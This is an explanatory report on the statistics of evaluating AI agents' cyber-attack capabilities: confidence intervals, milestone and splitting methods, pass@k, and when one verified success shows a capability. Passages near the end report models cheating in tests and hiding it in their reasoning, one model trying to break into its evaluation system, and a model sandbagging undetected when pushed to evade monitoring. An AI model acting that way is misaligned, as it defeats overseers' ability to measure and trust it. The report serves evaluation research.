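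AISI uses a hierarchical bootstrap for a different quantity, the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. It resamples both tasks and runs 1,000 times, and its chart shows bands covering the middle 50% and 95% of the results. Resampling tasks as well as runs is the right approach for a claim about similar tasks in general. The bands show how much the estimate depends on the tasks and runs in AISI's collection, but not the effect of tasks the collection lacks. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so resampling its runs on those tasks changes nothing. The bands also leave out errors in the estimated human completion times, which AISI discusses separately.

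For "The Last Ones", AISI instead plots the average number of steps completed at each token budget, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. The band shows the observed spread, but it has no fixed confidence level and doesn't measure uncertainty about the average. It also tends to widen as evaluators add runs, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow. If ten runs are independent and have no tied scores, the next run has a 2/11 chance, or about 18%, of falling outside their band. With five runs, the chance is about 33%.

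The band is particularly uninformative about full-chain success. A single complete run puts its upper edge at 32 steps, so the edge is the same whether an agent succeeded once in ten runs or nine times. Evaluators who publish such a chart should print the number of full-chain successes and its confidence interval beside the chart.

### Multiplying milestone rates

Evaluators can use milestones to estimate success rates that are too low to measure with a few full runs. If an agent has to pass nine stages and has an 80% chance of passing each one once it has passed the earlier ones, its chance of completing the chain is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

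Measuring the stages separately can give a more precise estimate for the same total budget. Suppose evaluators give each of the nine stages ten short runs, each with a ninth of a full run's budget. The product of the nine estimated success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 11 points for ten full runs. The advantage grows as success becomes rarer. With a 50% chance of success per stage, the full-chain rate is only 0.2%. Ten full runs would almost certainly all fail, while the short runs could still show the rate's order of magnitude.

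The calculation needs each stage to start from the states in which agents actually reach it. An agent may reach the fifth stage with most of its budget left and a clear record of the passwords it has found, or with few tokens and a misleading summary. For example, if half of the agents that reach a stage have plenty of tokens and pass it 90% of the time, while the other half pass it only 30% of the time, the correct rate for the stage is 60%. Evaluators who always start the stage from a prepared state with plenty of tokens will measure 90%. A prepared state can also make the rate too low, for example by omitting something useful that agents usually learn on the way.

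Differences between range instances also cause error when evaluators multiply stage success rates. Suppose success at two stages depends only on whether the same service works, and it works in half of all instances. If the evaluators test each stage on separate fresh instances, they get 50% for each and a product of 25%. But in a full run both stages use the same instance, so an agent that passes the first will also pass the second, and the true rate is 50%.

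### Splitting runs at milestones

Splitting avoids these errors by using the states that agents actually reach. Evaluators start a set of full runs and save the complete state whenever a run passes a milestone. They then continue from each saved state several times, with fresh randomness, and do the same at the next milestone.

Take ten runs, of which four reach a milestone. The evaluators continue five times from each of the four saved states, and 3 of the 20 continuations succeed. The estimated success rate is

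3 / (10 × 5) = 6%

The estimate is 4/10 × 3/20. It is unbiased even if some saved states are much more likely to lead to success than others. A state with a chance *V* of leading to success produces an average of 5*V* successes in five continuations, and dividing by five gives *V*, the same average contribution as a single continuation.

This argument holds only if each continuation restores the range, the agent's record and the unused budget, as in the branching experiments. Evaluators must also continue from all the saved states equally often, or choose among them at random. If they continue only from the runs that look best, the estimate will be too high. If an agent reaches the objective without passing the milestone, that run counts as one full success out of the ten original runs, and leaving it out would make the estimate too low.

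Continuations from the same state share their history up to that point, so the 20 continuations aren't independent runs. The confidence interval should therefore group them by original run. Splitting can't help if no run passes the first milestone, so the early milestones need to be easy enough that several runs reach them.

### The methods of Phuong and colleagues

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways of estimating how likely an AI agent is to complete a very difficult task. The milestone method splits the task into stages, starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already completed by a human-written solution, and multiplies the success rates of the stages. The expert best-of-N method is for tasks the agent can't solve even with milestones. At each step, the model writes several possible actions, and a human expert goes through them from most to least probable and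 picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks action number *i*, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action and 1/6 for the second.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten programming, logic and mathematics tasks with two to eight milestones each. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o could solve these tasks often enough to measure their success rates directly. The researchers ran each task 100 times in full and each milestone 100 times. They started each later stage from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage, which makes their version of the milestone method a form of splitting.

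When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone answer correctly and in order, the measured success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. The rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks when only the final answer had to be correct, and the milestone estimate was too low for all seven.

| Task | Full runs, all milestones required | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
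|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone method thus accurately estimated success along the prescribed path, but many agents reached the right answer another way, including in about a third of all runs of the freon task. The count of seven slightly overstates the problem, because the measured rates used for comparison come from only 100 runs. For two of the seven tasks, the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, with a standard error of about four points. The gaps in the other five tasks are large enough to show a real bias.

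The expert method's estimates were too low for every task, usually by a wide margin. The method at least halves the estimate at each step, even when almost any action would make progress. The doubling task shows this most clearly. After eight halvings, the method estimated a 0.4% success rate for an agent that succeeded 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues also argue that no conversion formula could fix the method. Adding trivial steps to an easy task lowers its estimate without making the task harder, so an easy task and a hard one can end up with the same score.

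The size of the milestone bias depends on how many routes a range offers. "The Last Ones" has a planned sequence of stages, so most successful agents probably pass through them in order. Zero Energy has no planted route, so milestones taken from one successful run could miss other routes. Evaluators can check for this bias by counting how many full-chain successes skipped a milestone.

### Bounds from failed milestones

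*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) later showed that when an agent fails in every run at every milestone, what evaluators can conclude depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

The researchers consider four milestones with ten failures at each. If the milestones are equally hard, which is the least favorable case for the bound, the highest success rate per milestone compatible with all 40 failures at 97.5% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.006%. Because an attacker can try many times, they also ask how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an attacker can make while the chance of completing the chain stays below 1%.

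If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In *B* attempts, such a run can end in *B* − 3 places, so the chance of at least one is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough, and the chance stays below 1% for only up to 10 attempts.

An agent on a range usually keeps its access and stolen passwords when a command fails, so the second limit is probably closer to the truth within a single run. Starting each run on a fresh instance, however, erases all progress between runs. Evaluators should state which kind of failure their bound assumes, because the same 40 failures can support a strong or weak claim depending on that assumption.

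Both limits also assume that, whatever happened earlier in a real attempt, the agent's chance of passing a stage is never higher than it is from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone tests don't check this, and that a limit on the average chance isn't enough. In the example of the service that works in half of all instances, the average pass rate for the second stage is 50%, but it is 100% for agents that have passed the first. A few full runs, or splitting from states that agents actually reached, would provide some check.

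### A complete result statement

A count and an interval are of little use unless readers also know how the evaluators obtained them. UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 gives the number of attempts, the token limit, the starting position and the main differences between the range and a real network. It includes 95% intervals for an exploit development benchmark but none for the 1 success in 10 attempts on the range. It also doesn't state whether each attempt used a fresh instance, whether any runs were excluded, or when the evaluators decided to stop at ten.

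A statement with all of these details can still be short. This one describes an imaginary trial:

> Agent A (model version 2.1, scaffold version 5, temperature 1.0) reached the final objective of Range B in 3 of 10 counted runs, an estimated success rate of 30% (two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval: 7% to 65%). The agent started inside the network without credentials and faced no active defenders. Each run used a new range instance and had a limit of 100 million tokens, with no time limit. One run had succeeded by 50 million tokens. We fixed the number of counted runs at ten before the trial. We started eleven runs, excluded one because a server failed before the agent's first command, and replaced it under a rule written in advance. Counting it as a failure would give 3 of 11 (6% to 61%), and as a success, 4 of 11 (11% to 69%). The interval assumes independent runs and applies to new instances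 of Range B under these conditions. It does not cover other networks or errors shared by every instance.

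## When one successful compromise is evidence of capability

Three full-chain successes in ten runs leave the success rate open anywhere between 7% and 65%. They may still settle a simpler question, whether the agent can compromise the range at all, because one genuine success is enough for that. People who cite such results often slide from this claim to stronger ones:

| Claim | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
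|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent can compromise this range | One verified success | A long series of failures under favorable conditions |
| Rate | The agent succeeds in about 30% of runs | Enough runs for a narrow interval around 30% | A count far from 30% |
| Reliability | The agent succeeds in at least 90% of runs | 29 successes in a row (for 95% confidence) | A few failures |

After Claude Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. This is a claim about whether the model can carry out such attacks, not how often it would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, but an agent with an 80% success rate would do so about 7% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the model is reliable.

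### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply philosophers' work on human abilities to AI models. They imagine a man called Kevin who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict doesn't show that he can do it, since he may have guessed. Even a long series of correct verdicts doesn't show it if he has memorized those particular vases, or if he is picking out the most worn vases and these happen to be the forgeries. But he doesn't lose the ability when bad lighting makes him fail.

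On one proposed definition, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt, sampling settings and scaffold. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, whether or not the model has intentions. Researchers can test this by changing the input and checking that the output changes when the edit matters to the task and stays the same when it doesn't.

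On a range, evaluators could rename the machines and replace the passwords. An agent that had worked out its route from what it found should do about as well as before, while one that had memorized details of the range would do worse. Because an agent's output varies from run to run even when the range stays the same, evaluators would have to compare success rates rather than outputs.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs in which the model wasn't trying. In an intrusion trial, this would reasonably exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. But an evaluator could also dismiss an ordinary failure as a lack of trying, which would inflate the success rate. Harding and Sharadin therefore want researchers to decide in advance what counts as trying, and they trust the result less when the model tries in only a narrow range of cases.

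By Harding and Sharadin's definition, one compromise is some evidence of a capability but doesn't establish it. They defend requiring reliability with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which picks each token uniformly at random. UNIFORM could produce any output, including a complete attack, yet hardly anyone would call it a capable hacker. The example is convincing because the odds are so extreme. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular 20-token command once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so retrying would be pointless. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred runs is much more useful to an attacker. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, even a single case may be a concern.

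Their definition also requires success across different cases, not just repeated success in one. An agent that broke into Zero Energy every time but failed on every other network would be reliable on that one network, but it wouldn't have a general ability to compromise company networks.

### The argument from one success

The case for treating a single success as evidence of a dangerous capability has four premises:

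1. The success was real, meaning that the agent reached the final objective.
2. The agent's own actions produced it.
3. It didn't depend on a fault peculiar to the test.
4. An attacker can retry, so a low success rate is enough.

A run can register as a success even though the agent never compromised the network. The marking program may have a bug, or the agent may find the final value in a file that someone left in the wrong place. If such false successes occur in 1% of runs, an agent with no relevant ability has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one in ten runs. An institute that tested 20 such agents ten times each would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

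Agents can also produce false successes by cheating, which AISI defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task. AISI warns that cheating can make a model appear to have a capability it lacks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives figures for five models that had to find hidden strings in simulated environments. The models tried to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). Some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the target.

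These percentages count attempts, many of which may have failed, although AISI's automated monitor may also have missed some attempts. If one attempt in ten led to a false success, about 1% of runs would contain a false success, the same rate as in the example above.

### Checking the run

Evaluators can check a success by reading the transcript, replaying the actions on a fresh instance, and rerunning the agent from just before the decisive step.

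A reviewer can use the transcript to trace where the final value came from and how the agent obtained each password it used. According to CyberScoop, AISI currently detects cheating through manual review and monitoring by language models, but says this may not always work. Reviewers probably need both, since a run can use tens of millions of tokens.

Evaluators should follow the commands and their results, because the model's own account is unreliable. The Decoder reports that when AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Claude Opus 4.7 left no visible reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action in 40%.

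Some checks can be part of the scoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this for ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in which a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. The model has to retrieve a newly generated secret value by running code on the target, and an AI judge has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. On a range with no planned route, such as Zero Energy, a judge can't compare the attack with an intended one, but it can check that the agent stayed within the rules.

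Evaluators can replay the agent's actions on a fresh instance to test whether the success depended on something peculiar to the original one, and they can use the same method to measure how reliable a range is. If the actions work again, leftovers from an earlier run aren't the explanation. A failed replay is harder to interpret, since a small difference in timing may have stopped it, so evaluators should try several before they reject the success. A replay can't show how the agent found the route, because the same actions would work whether the agent reasoned it out, guessed it or remembered it.

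To check whether a success was lucky, evaluators can restore the range and the agent to their states just before the decisive step, then let the agent continue 20 times. If the agent completes the step in 18 of those runs, luck at that step is a poor explanation for the original success. If it completes the step only once, the original success was probably lucky. Evaluators should leave the original success out of the count because they chose the restore point based on it. This test doesn't measure whether the agent was lucky to reach that point.

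A success that depended on a lucky step can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose half of all runs reach the decisive step, 5% of those get past it, and every run that gets past it succeeds. The success rate is then 2.5%, and an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success.

### Recalled attacks and weakened targets

Sometimes the agent clearly carried out the attack but used a method it remembered. In one task of ExploitBench, another exploit-development test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a description of a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model failed to turn this flaw into a working attack, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to run its own code. OpenAI suspects that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the model's perfect score on the benchmark.

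OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second version of the test, built from 20 V8 flaws disclosed more recently. GPT-6 Astra again achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of skill with unfamiliar flaws. But recall can also be dangerous, because an attacker whose target still has an old flaw gains as much from a remembered attack as from a new one. Harding and Sharadin would describe recall as a specific ability, limited to settings that contain only what the model has already seen.

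Human help would also undermine the claim that the agent did the work. OpenAI had experts supervise GPT-6 Astra as it searched a widely used browser and an operating system for unknown flaws, but didn't let the experts offer knowledge or ideas.

The browser test also shows how to deal with a faulty target. GPT-6 Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that the experts later found lacked some of the real product's protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The second success shows that the model could succeed with those protections in place. However, it already had an attack that worked on the weaker version, so the result doesn't show how often it would succeed if it started with the official release.

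Deliberately simplifying a test can limit a claim in the same way. Irregular reports that, in a separate test, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code. The test ran without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that isolates such code from the rest of the computer. A full attack on an ordinary browser would also have to get past that barrier, so the success is good evidence that the model can carry out one part of an attack.

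When every instance has the same fault, as with Zero Energy's setup error, replaying the actions on another instance doesn't help. Evaluators have to correct the range and run the agent again.

### What retries can achieve

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an agent succeeds in 6.7% of attempts, an attacker who can make ten attempts has an even chance of at least one success. With 100 attempts, a rate of 0.7% is enough. A claim that an agent "can" compromise a network is therefore useful only with some idea of how many attempts it might take.

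To estimate pass@*k* from *n* runs with *c* successes, evaluators can calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains no success:

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. After 3 successes in 10 runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The only possible group of ten contains all ten runs, so the estimate of pass@10 would be 100% if at least one run succeeded. Ten runs are therefore too few for a useful estimate of pass@10.

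Both formulas can mislead when an attacker keeps returning to the same network. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time on average, either because every network gives it a 30% chance or because half of all networks give it a 60% chance and the other half none:

| Attempts | Every network 30% | Half 60%, half 0% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two on the same network | 51% | 42% |
| Ten on the same network | 97% | 50% |
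| Ten, each on a different network | 97% | 97% |

If *p*ᵣ is the success rate on network *r*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts on a randomly chosen network is

1 − mean of (1 − *p*ᵣ)ᵏ

For a given average success rate, differences between networks can only lower the chance that repeated attempts on one network will succeed at least once. A criminal who would accept any victim can move on after a failure, so they don't need to worry about these differences. But if half of the networks can't be breached, a spy who wants one particular company's secrets has a 50% chance of finding that no number of attempts will work.

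Whether retrying helps an attacker therefore depends on the source of the variance. Model variance and scaffold variance give an attacker a new chance with every attempt. Environment variance does so only if the relevant condition changes between attempts, as when a service that started badly works after a restart. If a network lacks the weakness that the agent knows how to use, every attempt will fail. A trial with one run on each fresh instance can't distinguish these cases, and a trial on one range can't show differences between whole networks.

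Irregular's Atomic challenges seem to provide a real example. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 52% success rate in evasion. If it had that chance on every evasion challenge, it would have a 97% chance of solving any given one within five attempts. But it solved only 20 of the suite's 22 challenges at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two categories, so the two challenges it never solved, despite retries, must both have been in evasion.

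### When a failed attempt raises the alarm

An attacker on a real network, unlike an agent on AISI's undefended ranges, may not get ten attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens will eventually succeed with probability

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

The bottom of the fraction is the probability that a given attempt ends the campaign, through either success or discovery.

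| Success rate per attempt | No detection | 5% of failures detected | 20% detected | 50% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 90% | 68% | 46% |
| 5% | 100% | 51% | 21% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% | 5% | 2% |

Detection hurts an attacker most when its success rate is low, because that is when it depends most on retries. If defenders notice one failure in five, an agent with a 30% success rate is still a serious threat to a single network, while an agent with a 1% rate will usually be caught before it succeeds.

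Attackers can get around this by attacking many targets. With a 1% success rate and one attempt at each of 1,000 companies, they would expect about ten successes, even if every failure raised an alarm. Companies may share warnings, though, and a defense that one company develops against the agent may protect others.

Tests with defenders give better evidence about retries. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated attack campaigns, includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, as well as simulated employees with different levels of security awareness. Success there is stronger evidence that the agent can deal with opposition, although simulated defenders can't fully reproduce how real ones behave.

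### One verified success or a rate?

The safety argument for acting on one verified success is that missing a dangerous capability would be worse than putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model. If it would be 100 times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of the capability exceeds about 1%. A verified success raises the probability far above that, and waiting for a precise success rate could take dozens more runs.

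A measured rate that seems too low to matter may also soon be out of date, because attackers can try better prompts and larger budgets, and developers keep improving their models. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one.

People who want a success rate can reply that the amount of harm depends on it. In 1,000 independent attempts, an agent with a 1% success rate would produce about 10 compromises, and one with a 60% rate about 600. Defenders would prepare differently for the two. A single success also no longer distinguishes between models after several of them have solved the same range. Safeguards have drawbacks too, and OpenAI warns that its extra checks on GPT-6 Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems.

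The safety argument is stronger for deciding whether to take precautions, provided evaluators have verified the success. A success rate is needed to decide how extensive the precautions should be, whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, and how much harm to expect.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra followed a similar sequence. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, after more testing, it said it now believed the model had reached that level.

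### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model reaches the level OpenAI calls "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, using exploits of all severity levels. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Neither condition includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget. The word "many" in the first condition requires success on a variety of systems, but a model could apparently meet it by succeeding once on each. The second condition doesn't even specify a number of targets. Both are existence claims, although the first is broader.

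OpenAI's evidence likewise combines benchmark scores with individual successes against a browser and an operating system. OpenAI doesn't state how many times the model attempted either target. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the model could use up to 64 subagents in these tests, so a single run could contain dozens of parallel attempts at the same problem.

Two evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model without a success rate or a precise definition of a well-protected target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's browser and operating system successes don't contradict this finding, since the two companies used different tests. One verified success on a suitable target also shows that the model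 can compromise such a target, even if it fails on others. But Irregular's result is a reason to doubt that the model would succeed on most of them.

### How evaluators combine attempts

Recent reports use several scoring rules, and the same model can look quite different under each:

| Test | Scoring rule | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Solved in at least one of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
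| CyScenarioBench | Solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 59% | 27% |

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. A pass@4 score counts a challenge as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so the same score can reflect very different success rates on a single attempt. Sol's 68.7% could mean that it solved 68.7% of the challenges every time and the others never, or that it had a 25% chance on every attempt at every challenge, since 1 − 0.75⁴ is about 68%. OpenAI also reports pass@1, which measures the single-attempt success rate directly.

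Irregular reports both the number of CyScenarioBench scenarios each model solved and its average success rate on those scenarios, with each scenario weighted equally. Astra solved nine, with an average success rate of about 66%, and Sol solved six, with an average of 45%. Together, these figures show that Astra solved more scenarios and was more consistent on those it solved.

ExploitBench has a more generous rule. OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each of 41 known flaws and awards full credit if any attempt leads to arbitrary code execution, meaning the model can run any code. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would get full credit for a flaw 41% of the time. If every attempt falls short, the model still gets credit for each of 16 intermediate capabilities it demonstrated in at least one attempt, so its score for a flaw can be higher than any single attempt would have earned.

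Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos Preview includes both existence claims and rates, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter of the model's system card. Outside testers found that the model was the first to solve a private cyber range from start to finish. In a test on the Firefox browser, it achieved full code execution in 72.4% of attempts. When Anthropic removed the two most-exploited flaws, that rate fell to 4.4%, although the total success rate, which includes lesser results, was still 85.2%.

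The model could achieve full code execution both before and after the change, so the claim that it can would hold in either case. The success rates show how much it relied on two particular flaws. Even at 4.4%, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one full success. But if the remaining successes came from a few favorable starting points, retrying from the others might never work.

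### Why failures prove less

A few failures are much weaker evidence than one verified success. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an agent is equally likely to have a 0% or a 10% success rate at compromising a range. An agent with a 10% success rate fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, so ten failures lower the probability that the agent is capable from 50% to 26%.

Now suppose the ten runs include a success that passes every check. If 1% of runs produce a false success and the checks catch 95% of these, an incapable agent would get this result only 0.5% of the time. An agent with a 10% success rate would get it about 65% of the time. The probability that the agent is capable therefore rises from 50% to 99%.

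The difference is even larger for rarer successes. If the capable agent succeeds in only 1% of runs, ten failures lower the probability from 50% to 47%, while a verified success raises it to 95%. Only a much longer series of failures can give a low upper bound on the success rate.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The model may refuse the task, the scaffold may cut off a slow command, or the range may be impossible to solve. AISI once gave a model a misconfigured task with no solution, and the model responded by trying to break into the evaluation system.

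A model might even fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The tests were designed to provoke this behavior, so they aren't evidence that the model held back in ordinary cyber evaluations. Still, a model can easily hide an ability by failing, but it can't produce a genuine success without having the ability.

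AISI's description of the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" reflects this difference between successes and failures. A success shows the least that a model can do. In April, AISI reasoned in the same way about Mythos Preview's failure on "Cooling Tower", cautioning that it didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later checkpoint completed that range in AISI's next published tests.

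A verified success sets a floor on what a model can do, but the model's true success rate can still be lower than the observed one. An agent with a true rate of 15% would succeed in three or more of ten runs about 18% of the time, so a reported rate of 30% could easily be too high. More runs could lower that estimate, but the verified success would still show that the model is capable of the compromise.
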